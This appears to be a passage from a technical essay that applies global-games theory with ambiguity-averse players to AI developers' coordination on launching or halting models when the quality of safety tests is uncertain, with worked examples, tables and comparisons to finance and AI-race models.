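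The explanation starts with a developer whose signal equals y. At every precision, it expects θ to be y and half its rivals to have higher signals. If y is also everyone's cutoff, its payoff from deploying is y − 1/2 whatever ξ is. When y is below 1/2, this payoff is negative, and there is always exactly one equilibrium with a strict cutoff, above y. Any other equilibria have permissive cutoffs, below y, and ambiguity can remove these. A permissive cutoff requires developers with bad results to deploy anyway because the test is too poor to take seriously, and maxmin developers cannot rely on that if the test might be good.

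When y is above 1/2, the same developer's payoff is positive at every precision, and there is always an equilibrium cutoff below y. Strict equilibria above y exist if at least one precision in the range would produce them, because the score is the lowest payoff across the range, so one negative payoff is enough. So when deploying is the ex-ante Laplacian action, ambiguity never removes the extra equilibria in this game. It may add some if the range comes to include precisions low enough to produce several equilibria.

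Ui illustrates the first case with η = 2. If ξ is known to be 0.37 and y is, say, 0.48, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs at about −1.46, −0.16 and 3.18. If ξ can instead be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.56, only the cutoff at 3.18 remains, even though the range adds only better tests. At a precision of 0.56, bad results are informative enough to rule out both permissive cutoffs, while the strict cutoff remains because good results may still be worth little. Ui proves that when y is below 1/2, either raising the top of the range or lowering the bottom far enough always leaves one equilibrium.

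Lowering the bottom of the range of ξ can have extreme results. Let y be 0.4 and η be 2. If ξ is known to be 0.1, there are three equilibria, with cutoffs near −7.8, −1.1 and 13. The signals have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so almost everyone deploys at the lowest cutoff and almost nobody does at the highest. If ξ may be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, the only equilibrium has a cutoff of about 12,000. Even with the noisiest tests in that range, a signal of 12,000 is about 120 standard deviations above the mean, so in practice nobody deploys.

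Deleting dominated strategies in rounds shows where that number comes from. A developer with a signal below −8 holds back even if everyone else deploys, because it expects θ to be negative if ξ is 0.1. Every developer therefore knows that rivals with signals below −8 hold back. If ξ is 0.0001, signals have a standard deviation of 100, and nearly 47% of rivals are below −8. The signal is then almost uninformative, so the developer expects θ to be about 0.4, which is not enough to make up for a 47% chance that a given rival holds back. This rules out deploying at any signal up to about 1,300. In the next round, practically all rivals hold back, so a developer would have to expect θ to reach 1 before deploying alone. At a precision of 0.0001, a signal gets only about 1/20,000 of the weight in that expectation, so it takes a signal of 12,000 to raise it from 0.4 to 1.

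The deletion takes three rounds here, compared with many when tests are accurate and their precision is known. It takes fewer because developers use one end of the range of possible precisions to rule out deploying after bad results, and the other end to treat those results as common among their rivals.

Ui also notes that the cutoff becomes extremely sensitive to public information when the lowest precision is very small. In this example, raising y by 0.01 lowers the cutoff by about 200. That makes no practical difference when the cutoff is 12,000, but raising y above 1/2 does. At y = 0.6, the same range of precisions produces several equilibria, with cutoffs that include −12 and 8,000. Whether ambiguity settles the outcome therefore depends on whether the shared evidence was initially slightly discouraging or slightly encouraging.

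A lowest precision of 0.0001 implies a typical test error of 100 on a scale where everything that matters for coordination happens between 0 and 1. It is better read as allowing for the possibility that the test is worthless than as a literal estimate of its quality. That may be appropriate for some evaluations, but where people can set a reasonable minimum for a test's quality, the effect is closer to the modest shifts in the table of cutoffs.

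### The general theorem

The formal results in Ui's paper, which *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2025, cover many payoffs other than θ + l − 1 and many kinds of ambiguity other than unknown precision. They rest on five assumptions:

- A1: The payoff from deploying does not fall as more of the others deploy, and the payoff from holding back does not rise.
- A2: The payoff from deploying does not fall as θ rises, and the payoff from holding back does not rise.
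- A3: Under each prior, a higher signal makes higher values of θ more likely.
- A4: Expected payoffs change smoothly, without jumps, as the signal, the rivals' cutoff or the prior changes.
- A5: Very bad signals make holding back the best action even if everyone else deploys, and very good ones make deploying the best action even if nobody else does.

A1 and A2 are stronger than the standard theory needs. With a single prior, only the difference between the two payoffs matters, and that difference only needs to rise with θ and with the share deploying. A maxmin player may evaluate the two actions under different priors, so the assumptions must restrict each payoff separately. A1 and A2 hold easily in the linear game, where the payoff from holding back is always 0, but they can fail when a release harms or benefits developers who held back.

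Under these assumptions, all strategies that survive deletion lie between the lowest and highest equilibrium cutoffs. If these cutoffs are equal, only one cutoff strategy survives.

Ui's Proposition 2 gives a way to check whether the maxmin game has exactly one equilibrium. It replaces that game with a collection of fictitious games, one for each pair of priors a and b, which may be the same. In each fictitious game, players evaluate holding back under a and deploying under b. If every fictitious game has exactly one equilibrium cutoff, k(a, b), and these cutoffs are bounded, the maxmin game also has exactly one equilibrium. Its cutoff is the minimum over a of the maximum of k(a, b) over b. Doubts about deploying therefore raise the cutoff, and doubts about holding back lower it.

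When the payoff from holding back is constant, a makes no difference and only the doubts about deploying remain. By Proposition 3, the highest equilibrium cutoff in the ambiguous game is then the highest that any single prior would produce, whether or not there are other equilibria. The table of cutoffs is based on this rule. A corollary is that if the prior that produces this cutoff would give a unique equilibrium on its own, the ambiguous game also has a unique equilibrium.

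Proposition 5 generalises the example with the cutoff of 12,000. It assumes that holding back is both the constant-payoff action and the ex-ante Laplacian action. For any fixed top of the range of precisions, even the lowest equilibrium cutoff then rises above any chosen number as the bottom of the range approaches zero. Only one equilibrium remains if, in addition, each game with a known and very low precision has at most one equilibrium with a very high cutoff, as the linear game does.

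Both requirements matter for the application to AI. If a developer's loss from holding back depends on what rivals do, holding back is not a constant-payoff action, and ambiguity lowers its score as well. If deploying were the constant-payoff action, ambiguity would push developers towards deploying. If developers' shared evidence already favours deployment, ambiguity still makes them more cautious wherever there was one equilibrium, but where there were several, it does not reduce them to one.

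Randomising does not help a maxmin developer here, although such players can value it as a hedge. Tossing a coin between deploying and an action with a constant payoff shrinks the gains and losses from deploying in the same proportion under every prior, so it never does better than the better of the two actions. Ui confirms that when one action has a constant payoff, these equilibria remain equilibria if players may randomise.

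### Fearing that one's own test is flattering

So far all the tests have shared the same unknown precision. Laskar (2012), in *Ambiguity and Coordination in a Global Game Model of Financial Crises*, objects that players who are unsure about the quality of signals have no reason to think that everyone's signals are equally good. In Laskar's model, a two-player game between creditors, the unknown is a bias. Each signal is

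x_i = θ + μ_i + ε_i

where the bias μ_i lies somewhere in a known range and may differ between the two players.

When a developer considers deploying, its own test may overstate θ, and its rival's test may understate θ, leading the rival to hold back. The worst case combines the highest bias in its own test with the lowest in its rival's. Both developers reason this way, although their worst cases cannot both be true. Maxmin allows this because each developer evaluates only its own action.

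The linear game with a flat prior, where ambiguity about precision had no effect, shows how much this adds. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each bias can be anything from −0.25 to 0.25. Without any bias, the cutoff is 0.5. If the bias is unknown but the same for both tests, developers subtract 0.25 from their results, and the cutoff rises to 0.75. A developer at the cutoff still thinks its rival has a 50% chance of deploying. If the biases can differ, it puts that chance at only 24%, and the cutoff rises to 1.01. About half of the total increase comes from distrust of one's own test, and the rest comes from fear of what the rival's test shows.

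Laskar calls the second part a fall in perceived coordination. In the creditors' game, errors are uniformly distributed. If they range from -0.5 to 0.5 and the bias can range from -0.1 to 0.1, a player at the cutoff acts as if the other player has a 32% chance of joining instead of 50%. The chance falls to zero once the possible bias is as large as the largest error.

Accurate tests do not solve this problem if the bias remains uncertain. If the errors and the range of biases in the linear game both shrink towards zero, but the errors shrink faster, the cutoff approaches 1 rather than the standard theory's 1/2. The developers then hold back at every θ where holding back is an equilibrium. *Ambiguity and perceived coordination in a global game* (Laskar, 2014) similarly concludes that small amounts of uncertainty tend to select the equilibrium that is worse for all players.

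A safety evaluation that measures the wrong thing, or that the model can recognise, is arguably better described as biased than as imprecise. Developers can choose between a common bias and separate ones by using the same test or different tests. If they all use the same test, each still has to worry that the test makes the models look safer than they are, but no longer that its rivals are seeing a more pessimistic signal. Ui accepts Laskar's point about different tests and shows that the general theorem also covers players who think their own precision may differ from their rivals'.

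### How much depends on maxmin

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, is milder than maxmin. The player gives every prior a weight, works out the expected payoff of an action under each, and averages these after passing them through a function φ that counts losses more heavily than gains:

score = Σ (weight of prior) × φ(expected payoff under that prior)

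Ui suggests φ(u) = −e^(−αu)/α, where α measures aversion to ambiguity. When α is close to zero, the player roughly averages over the priors, and as α grows without limit, the model approaches maxmin. Ui shows that the game keeps its strategic complementarities at any α and expects ambiguity to have weaker effects than under maxmin, but leaves the details to later research.

The pass/fail game shows roughly how much aversion the result needs. Suppose that q is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal weight, and that rivals deploy only after a pass. A developer with a pass then gets −1 from deploying if q is 0.6 and 1.7 if q is 0.9, an average of 0.35. If α is below about 0.4, it deploys, so the game has two equilibria, one in which developers follow their own results and one in which nobody deploys. If α is higher, only the second remains. The result therefore needs only moderately strong aversion in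 this game, not the extreme pessimism of maxmin.

The cutoff of 12,000 is far more fragile. It depends entirely on precisions close to 0.0001, which are a tiny part of the range. If developers give equal weight to every precision from 0.0001 to 0.1 and are neutral towards ambiguity, there are again at least three equilibria, some with permissive cutoffs. So to predict that nobody will deploy, an analyst has to know both that developers cannot rule out a worthless test and that they care a great deal about that possibility.

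The result also depends on the updating rule. Prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating agree in the pass/fail game but differ in the linear game. In the last example, a developer with a signal of −8 held back whatever the others did. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, the same developer adopts the precision that makes its signal most likely, which is about 0.014. At that precision it still expects θ to be 0.34, so it deploys if the others do. The more alarming the signal, the less precise this developer takes the test to be. Under this rule, everyone deploying becomes an equilibrium, and ambiguity no longer singles out holding back. Experiments are needed to determine which rule people use.

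### Plans that players later abandon

A further objection is that a maxmin developer's choice can depend on when it decides. In the pass/fail game with q between 0.6 and 0.9, suppose that all of a developer's rivals will deploy regardless of their test results. Before running its own test, the developer chooses a plan. Deploying regardless of the result earns 0.5 on average at any q. Deploying only after a pass earns 1.5q − 0.5, which is 0.4 if q is 0.6 and 0.85 if q is 0.9. A maxmin developer compares the worst cases, 0.5 and 0.4, and plans to ignore the test. But if the test comes back as a fail, the worst-case payoff from deploying is −0.7, so the developer abandons its plan and holds back.

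This has two awkward consequences. First, if developers could bind themselves to plans before testing, everyone deploying would be an equilibrium, and ambiguity would no longer guarantee a unique equilibrium in this game. Second, a developer that foresees its own change of mind would rather not run the test, even if it were free, because its score is 0.5 without the test and 0.4 with it. Economists have long criticised theories in which people pay to avoid useful information, so a theory of safety evaluations with this feature needs defending.

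Kajii and Ui argue that players should judge actions after seeing their signals, but this leaves the conflict in place. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, try to remove it. They require a strategy to be best both before the game starts and at every later point where the player might have to act, without imposing an updating rule. For players with smooth ambiguity preferences, they prove that such strategies are the ones players would choose if they updated by a reweighted version of Bayes' rule, with weights that depend on how well the player expected to do under each prior. They argue that people who can see that ordinary updating will make them want to depart from their own plans, and who have some control over how they process information, would do better to process it differently.

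They also give an example of what can happen otherwise. A player who applies ordinary Bayesian updating sometimes exits early, although another available plan gives a higher payoff in every state. The player avoids that plan because they would not carry it through.

A drawback of this remedy is that, to stick to its plan after a fail, the developer in the pass/fail game would have to disregard every accuracy above two thirds only because those accuracies make the plan look bad. Hanany and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, which they attribute to Marciano Siniscalchi, that ambiguity should depend on what a person knows and not on what is at stake. They reply that a player at any given point still compares all its options using the same beliefs, so the remedy creates no new difficulty in analyzing the game. They only conjecture that their results carry over to maxmin players, the kind Ui's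 theorem concerns.

Ui's approach fits a company that waits for its test results before deciding whether to deploy. A company that has promised investors a launch date before testing begins is closer to the planner who intends to deploy whatever the results, and for such companies ambiguous tests may do little to rule out a joint launch.

Players who update prior by prior will still follow their original plans if their set of priors has a particular structure, called rectangular. But Hanany and colleagues point to a result by Andrew Ellis that rules out this solution for a game like Ui's. If the players' private information concerns their own types and they all share one rectangular set of priors, they must be neutral towards ambiguity before their signals arrive.

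## Theory: a joint launch and a joint halt under ambiguous signals

Ui applies the general theorem to two models of financial crises, one in which creditors may refuse to renew a loan and one in which speculators may attack a currency. Doubt about the quality of information makes the creditors' crisis more likely and the speculators' crisis less likely. The loan model can be rewritten as a game about jointly launching AI systems, and the currency model as a game about jointly halting them. Doubt about the quality of safety tests then leads developers to hold back in the launch game and to carry on in the halt game.

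Both games have very many players, a flat prior over θ, and private signals whose errors are normally distributed with precision ξ. With these assumptions, each game has exactly one equilibrium at every known precision. Ambiguity therefore only changes how safe or unsafe a model must be for the launch or the halt to succeed. There are no extra equilibria for it to remove, unlike in the linear game with shared evidence.

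### The launch game

*Coordination risk and the price of debt* (Morris and Shin, 2001) studies creditors who may ruin a sound project by pulling out early only because they fear that others will. In Ui's version, a creditor who pulls out gets collateral worth λ, while one who stays gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Now suppose the players are developers deciding whether to move their products onto a new kind of model. A developer that holds back sells its existing product for a sure payoff of λ, between 0 and 1. Deploying pays 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the launch succeeds if the share of developers holding back is below θ. A safer model can succeed with fewer developers deploying it, perhaps because customers and insurers need less reassurance. If everyone knew θ, then for any θ between 0 and 1, it would be an equilibrium for all developers to deploy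 and also for all to hold back.

With private signals, suppose that every developer deploys if its signal is above k. The share holding back is then Φ(√ξ(k − θ)). This share falls as θ rises, so the launch succeeds above a single threshold θ*, given by

Φ(√ξ(k − θ*)) = θ*

A developer whose signal is exactly k believes that θ is normally distributed around k with precision ξ. It therefore puts the chance that θ is above θ* at Φ(√ξ(k − θ*)). This is the left-hand side of the equation again, so the chance of success is θ* itself. Deploying has an expected payoff of θ* and holding back pays λ, so the developer is indifferent when θ* = λ. Substituting λ for θ* and solving for k gives the equilibrium cutoff:

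k(ξ) = λ + Φ⁻¹(λ)/√ξ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When everyone knows the precision, it affects the signal a developer needs but not the safety level at which the launch succeeds.

If λ is 0.6, a developer must be 60% sure of success before it deploys. Its signal must then exceed 0.6, by more if the test is noisier. The cutoff is about 0.625 when the test's precision is 100 (a typical error of 0.1) and 0.727 when the precision is 4 (a typical error of 0.5).

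Suppose the true precision is 100 but developers know only that it is between 4 and 100. Holding back is the constant-payoff action, so the theorem gives the highest cutoff in the range, 0.727. Test results still have an error of 0.1, so the launch threshold solves Φ(10(0.727 − θ*)) = θ*, which gives about 0.68 instead of 0.60.

For a model with θ = 0.65, 60% of developers deploy if they know that their tests are good. The launch succeeds because it can tolerate 65% holding back and only 40% do. Under ambiguity, only 22% get a result above the cutoff of 0.727, so the launch fails. If the tests really had a precision of 4, results would be spread out enough for 44% of developers to exceed the same cutoff, and the launch would succeed. The launch fails under ambiguity because developers apply a cutoff suited to poor tests to the results of good ones.

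### The halt game

In Morris and Shin's currency model, speculators pay to bet against a currency and profit if the government abandons its exchange-rate peg, which happens if enough of them attack. A currency is "ripe for attack" when an attack would succeed if enough speculators joined but the peg would otherwise hold. Morris and Shin note that the European exchange-rate mechanism was in this state for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. A halt to deploying a dangerous model might likewise be feasible for a long time without anyone starting it.

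Suppose developers are already deploying a model. A developer that continues gets 0 for certain. Joining a halt costs t and brings a gain of D if the share of developers joining exceeds θ. Only developers that joined get D, which might be public goodwill or better legal terms. A regulator could take the government's role by making the halt binding once enough developers ask for it, and by requiring fewer requests when the model is less safe.

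If developers join when their signals are below k, the share joining is again Φ(√ξ(k − θ)), and the halt succeeds below the same θ* as before. But a developer at the cutoff now hopes that θ is below θ*, and it puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. It is indifferent when (1 − θ*)D = t, so the halt threshold is 1 − t/D and the cutoff is

k(ξ) = (1 − t/D) + Φ⁻¹(1 − t/D)/√ξ

With t/D = 0.6, a halt succeeds below θ = 0.40 if everyone knows the precision. Players then join if their signal is below 0.375 when the precision is 100, or below 0.273 when it is 4. In a halt, carrying on is the action with a constant payoff, so under ambiguity players use the lowest cutoff. If the true precision is 100, the halt then succeeds only below about θ = 0.32. At θ = 0.35, ambiguity reduces the share joining from 60% to 22%, so the halt fails and those who joined stopped for nothing.

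| What developers know about precision (true value 100) | Launch succeeds above | Halt succeeds below |
|---|---|---|
| It is 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Between 4 and 100 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Between 1 and 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Between 0.25 and 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The columns mirror each other because λ and t/D are both 0.6. In each game, developers who dislike ambiguity want stronger evidence before they take the action whose payoff depends on θ and on the other players. They want better news about the model before they launch and worse news before they halt. Developers who dislike ambiguity are therefore not necessarily cautious about releasing models, since in the halt game that dislike keeps a dangerous model in use.

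### Which end of the range matters

The lowest precision in the range determined both results because developers needed to be more than 50% sure of success. If λ is 0.4, a developer in the launch game needs to be only 40% sure. With a noisy test, it can deploy even on a signal well below the threshold, since the model may well be safer than the result suggests. That is less likely with an accurate test, so the worst case is now the highest precision in the range.

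With a range of 4 to 100 and a true precision of 100, ambiguity then has no effect on the launch. If the true precision is 4, ambiguity raises the threshold from 0.40 to about 0.44. Ui shows that the threshold has an upper limit in this case, about 0.46 here, however accurate the tests might be. When λ is above one half, there is no such limit, and the threshold approaches 1 as the lowest possible precision approaches zero. Almost no developer would then deploy a model with θ slightly above 1, even though any that did would succeed.

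Ui uses this to advise on preventing a debt crisis. When the collateral is worth more than half of the full repayment, creditors need to be convinced that the information cannot be very poor. When the collateral is worth less than that, they need to be convinced that the information cannot be very precise. The equivalent advice for a launch with λ = 0.6 is to establish a credible minimum for the quality of safety tests. Proving that the best tests might be better than people thought would change nothing.

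### Who might face which game

Business customers probably come closest to playing the launch game. A company that keeps its existing software knows roughly what it will get, but a new AI system may pay off only if enough other companies adopt it to support a supply of compatible products, trained staff and insurance. There are also many such companies, as the model requires.

The halt game better describes developers that already have models on the market, since a firm that stops alone loses revenue. But it makes the strong assumption that carrying on has the same payoff at every θ. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and capabilities above the safety threshold remain risky even during a pause, so neither racing nor pausing has a constant payoff. The halt game fits a developer that expects others to bear the harm, or that gives little weight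 to harm in the distant future. The paper also finds that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities take longer to become visible, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and better safety tests would not solve that problem.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the payoff of a company that always develops safely depends on its rival's choice but not on the risk of disaster. Ui shows that with a flat prior, an action can serve as the constant-payoff action even if its payoff depends on the other players, as long as it does not depend on θ. In Ui's example of a bank run, the amount that early withdrawers get depends on how many others withdraw but not on how the bank's investments turn out, so ambiguity makes runs more likely. By the same reasoning, ambiguity would push the companies in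 the race experiment towards developing safely. This is only suggestive, because an unsafe company earns less when its rival is unsafe too, which Ui's assumption A1 rules out.

Evaluators and regulators could face either game. An evaluator deciding whether to clear a model is in a launch game if it may benefit from clearing the model only when other evaluators do too, while declining carries little risk. Once the model is in use, the evaluator is in a halt game if objecting publicly may lose it access to the developer unless others object too, while staying silent carries little risk. Similarly, a regulator may hesitate to approve a product before its foreign counterparts do, and later hesitate to restrict it alone. Ambiguous tests would make these bodies slow to approve a model and slow to act against it afterwards.

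The number of players also matters. In Laskar's two-creditor game, both players must stay for the project to succeed when θ is between 0 and 1. If there is no ambiguity and the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, Laskar's formula gives a cutoff of 0.99 for λ = 0.6 and 0.01 for λ = 0.4. Each player at the cutoff thinks the other has a 50% chance of staying, which is too low to justify staying if λ is 0.6 but more than enough if it is 0.4. So if two leading developers depended on each other, a small change in what they earn by holding back might move them from accepting almost every joint launch to refusing almost every one, or the reverse. The smooth thresholds in the table are more realistic for an industry with many adopters.

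### Tests known to be poor

Before Ui added ambiguity to these games, Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, studied the effect of a loss of precision in private signals that everyone knows about. They find that the effect depends on which payoffs vary with θ. If none do, as in the launch and halt games so far, precision has no effect on the threshold, although ambiguity about precision does, as the table shows. Developers may therefore respond to doubt about a test's quality even where a known loss of quality would leave the outcome unchanged.

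If the payoff from success varies with θ, the two kinds of bad information have opposite effects. Suppose that a successful halt is worth 1.4 − θ, so that halting a more dangerous model is worth more, and that joining subtracts 0.6 from a player's payoff.

| Quality of the tests | Halt succeeds below |
|---|---|
| Precision known to be 25 | 0.46 |
| Precision known to be 4 | 0.52 |
| True precision 25, known only to be between 4 and 100 | 0.44 |

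Poor tests make a halt easier here because they leave a greater chance that the model is far more dangerous or far safer than the result suggests. A halt is worth a great deal if the model is far more dangerous, while a developer that joined loses only a fixed 0.6 if it is far safer. Iachan and Nenov explain in the same way why less precise information encourages currency attacks. Under ambiguity, the worst case for joining is the highest precision in the range, because it leaves the smallest chance of either extreme.

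A launch works similarly if the payoff from success is higher for a safer model and the payoff from failure is always 0. Tests known to be poor then make the launch easier, while ambiguity makes it harder. But a developer whose launch fails may lose more when the model is less safe, for instance because it has to compensate more people. If only the payoff from failure varies with θ, Iachan and Nenov's result implies that poor tests make a launch harder, as ambiguity does. This seems at least as plausible for AI as the case in which the two have opposite effects. If both payoffs vary, the effect of lower precision depends on which is more sensitive to θ.

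If developers also have shared evidence, poorer private tests make them rely more on that evidence, as in the linear game. Iachan and Nenov prove that this also happens in games like the launch and the halt when the shared evidence is very imprecise compared with private signals.

### Good models withheld and bad models released

Ambiguity harms the developers themselves in both games. In the launch game, at any θ above 0, each would earn 1 instead of 0.6 if they all deployed. Without ambiguity, they forgo that gain at values of θ up to 0.60, and with ambiguity, up to 0.68. At θ = 0.70, the launch succeeds in both cases, but ambiguity raises the share of developers who hold back and miss out from 23% to 60%, which lowers the average payoff from 0.91 to 0.76. In the halt game with D = 1, ambiguity lowers the average payoff at θ = 0.35 from 0.24 to −0.13.

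Iachan and Nenov separate two sources of loss in such games. The first is that misleading signals lead some players to take the wrong action, a risk each player takes into account when choosing. The second is that players do not take into account how their choices shift the threshold for everyone else, so a planner may be able to improve on the equilibrium.

The public may want a different threshold from the one the developers want. Suppose the public benefits when models above some safety standard are deployed and loses when models below it are deployed. The table shows the effect of allowing the precision to lie anywhere between 4 and 100 instead of fixing it at 100.

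| Public's standard | Effect in the launch game (0.60 to 0.68) | Effect in the halt game (0.40 to 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Worse: developers withhold more good models | Better: developers halt fewer good models |
| 0.5 | Worse: developers withhold more good models | Worse: more bad models stay in use |
| 0.7 | Better: developers launch fewer bad models | Worse: more bad models stay in use |

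A public with a strict standard of 0.7 would therefore welcome some doubt about the tests before a launch but want it resolved before a decision to halt. With a standard of 0.5, it would want the doubt resolved in both games. These comparisons assume that θ is on the same scale in both games. But θ also determines how many developers a launch or a halt needs, and those two requirements may not fit a common scale.

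The finance literature has a simpler view of welfare because it usually treats every crisis as bad. Laskar concludes that transparency helps when creditors must stay together, and suggests, without working out the model, that it could do harm when speculators might attack together. In the AI version, the counterpart of the speculators' attack is a halt, which is good if the model is dangerous. In that case, the argument against transparency for speculators becomes an argument for telling developers how good their tests are.

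Anyone who wants to prevent a halt therefore also has a reason to keep the quality of the tests vague. Ui interprets Thailand's currency crisis in a similar way. From November 1996, the central bank spent foreign reserves to defend the baht against repeated attacks, and it hid the losses by selling dollars in the forward market. Ui argues that doubt about the true level of reserves deterred speculators, and that without it the baht would have floated much earlier than 2 July 1997. This is weak evidence about ambiguity in particular, because hiding the losses could also have delayed the collapse by leading speculators to overestimate the reserves.

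Ui suggests that future research could study a planner who deliberately creates ambiguity to get a better outcome. In the launch game, a planner with a standard of 0.7 could reach it exactly by letting developers believe that the precision might be as low as 2.8. Paying developers an extra 0.1 to hold back would raise the threshold to the same level without ambiguity. The payment looks more reliable because it would work even if developers were indifferent to ambiguity. In the halt game, if developers know only that the precision is between 4 and 100, reducing the cost of joining from 0.60 to about 0.56 would restore the original threshold of 0.40.

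Deliberate vagueness may also convey information. Iachan and Nenov warn that assessing any disclosure policy requires considering a regulator's motives for releasing or withholding information. If a regulator is vague only about test results it dislikes, developers will eventually learn to treat vagueness as bad news. A planner would also find it hard to create doubt in only one game, because the same published evaluation may reach both customers considering adoption and developers considering a halt. Doubt about the evaluation's quality could delay the adoption of a good model and also protect a bad one already in use.

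## Theory: shared harm and competition between developers

In the launch game, a developer that held back earned the same amount whatever its rivals released. For real developers, the payoff from waiting may depend on what rivals release. If a rival's unsafe model causes a disaster, the damage and the new laws that follow can harm firms that released nothing, and if the rival's model turns out well, a firm that waited may lose customers. Both possibilities make it harder to satisfy A1 and A2, the assumptions in Ui's theorem about how payoffs change with the share of developers deploying and with safety.

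### Harm that reaches developers who hold back

A2 requires that the payoff from holding back not rise with θ. Shared harm makes it rise, because a developer that releases nothing is still better off when its rivals' models are safe. A simple way to represent this is to add Hθ to both payoffs in the linear game, so that deploying pays θ + l − 1 + Hθ and holding back pays Hθ. This assumes that somebody will certainly release a model of this kind. Ui does not analyse this case, so the derivation below is new, but it uses only Ui's linear game.

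With a single prior, the new term makes no difference, because it drops out when a developer subtracts one expected payoff from the other. A maxmin developer scores each action under the prior that is worst for that action:

score(deploy) = min over ξ of [(1 + H)m − Φ((k − m)/s)]

score(hold back) = min over ξ of [Hm]

As before, m is the value of θ that the developer expects if the precision is ξ, and k is the rivals' cutoff. m is lowest at the highest precision when the signal is below y, the mean of the shared evidence, and at the lowest precision when the signal is above y. If H is very large, Hm dominates both scores, so the developer evaluates both actions at whichever precision makes m lowest. The harm then cancels when the developer compares the two actions, but it has determined how accurate the developer takes the test to be.

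Suppose y is 0.4, η is 2, rivals deploy when their signals exceed 0.1, and the precision can be anywhere from 0.0001 to 100. When H is very large, the advantage of deploying over holding back is about +0.38 for a signal just below 0.4 and −0.10 for a signal just above it. A slightly better test result can therefore make a developer switch from deploying to holding back.

H does not have to be enormous for this to happen. The table gives the advantage of deploying at three signals.

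| Developer's signal | No shared harm (H = 0) | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With H = 10, the developer deploys after a test result of 0.35 but holds back after 0.45. At 0.35, it mainly fears that the bad news is accurate, and that fear counts against both actions. But if the test is accurate, most rivals have also seen results near 0.35, well above their cutoff, and will deploy. At 0.45, it mainly fears that the good news is worthless, in which case rivals' results would be scattered so widely that about half fall below 0.1.

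Ui's proof relies on a lemma that a better signal always makes deploying more attractive relative to holding back. The lemma fails here, so the proof does too. Deploying still becomes more attractive as more rivals deploy, so deleting dominated strategies still leaves a most permissive and a most cautious equilibrium. These equilibria need not use cutoff strategies, though, so solving the equation for the cutoff may no longer find them. The game may still have only one equilibrium, but Ui's theorem no longer guarantees it.

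Ui suggests a way to cover games that A1 and A2 exclude. It uses a ranking of whole sets of beliefs from *Comparative statics with linear objectives* (Dziewulski and Quah, 2021), which extends the usual idea that one probability distribution puts more weight on higher values than another. A supplement to Dziewulski and Quah (2024) applies this ranking to choices over time under ambiguity. If better signals always lead to higher-ranked sets of beliefs, Ui expects the theorem to need only the standard condition on the difference between the two payoffs.

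That repair would not work for the example above. The payoff difference is θ + l − 1, which meets the standard condition, but the lemma still fails, so the sets of beliefs on either side of 0.4 cannot be ranked in the required way. The repair looks more promising for other kinds of ambiguity. If the unknown is a bias common to all the tests and the prior is flat, the worst case for both actions is always the largest bias. Shared harm then cancels completely, and a better signal always favours deploying.

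### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the single-prior version of this cancellation in a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two players choose when to deploy. The first to succeed takes almost the whole prize, and a failure ruins both. Each player times deployment by comparing the payoffs from going first and going second. The loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so increasing it does not delay deployment. It only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy even though the expected value, counting the risk, is negative.

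The harm cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway. If no other developer would release such a model, a developer's own release exposes everyone, itself included, and the harm counts in full against deploying. Suppose that in the linear game the first release of a new kind of model lowers every developer's payoff by c, and further releases add no harm. With a flat prior and n developers, a developer at the cutoff considers every number of deploying rivals from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, so it assigns probability 1/n to being the only one to deploy. The cutoff then rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + c/n.

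| Number of developers | Cutoff if c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| Very many | 0.50 |

Shared harm therefore strongly deters deployment when there are two developers but has almost no effect when there are many. If each release instead carried a separate risk, every developer would add c to its own losses by deploying, and the cutoff would be 1/2 + c for any number of developers. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether models fail for the same reasons.

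Other models of AI races differ from Tan's on deterrence for much the same reason. In a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, if misaligned AI would do enough harm, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race starts, while Tan's players take the rival's acceleration for granted. Tan's result depends mostly on that assumption, because a laboratory that is sure its rival will release has no reason to consider disasters it cannot prevent. If it is unsure, the size of the disaster matters again.

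In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find that the size of the disaster matters. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states fear losing control of AI much less than they fear losing the race, both race. As the fear of losing control grows, a mutual pause can become stable, and eventually each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

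### Fear of being left behind

Competition can give a firm a reason to deploy when its rival does. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each deploy now or wait one period. A firm with a safe AI model earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and firms that deploy together split the market. A firm that deploys an unsafe model incurs a liability and then withdraws the model. A firm that waits runs a private test, but a firm that deploys a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

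Suppose that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 5, the test catches every unsafe model, and the early firm keeps 70% of the market. If the two firms' risks have a correlation of 0.5 and both periods count equally, the model gives each firm these payoffs:

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploys early** | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| **Waits** | 0.30 | 0.44 |

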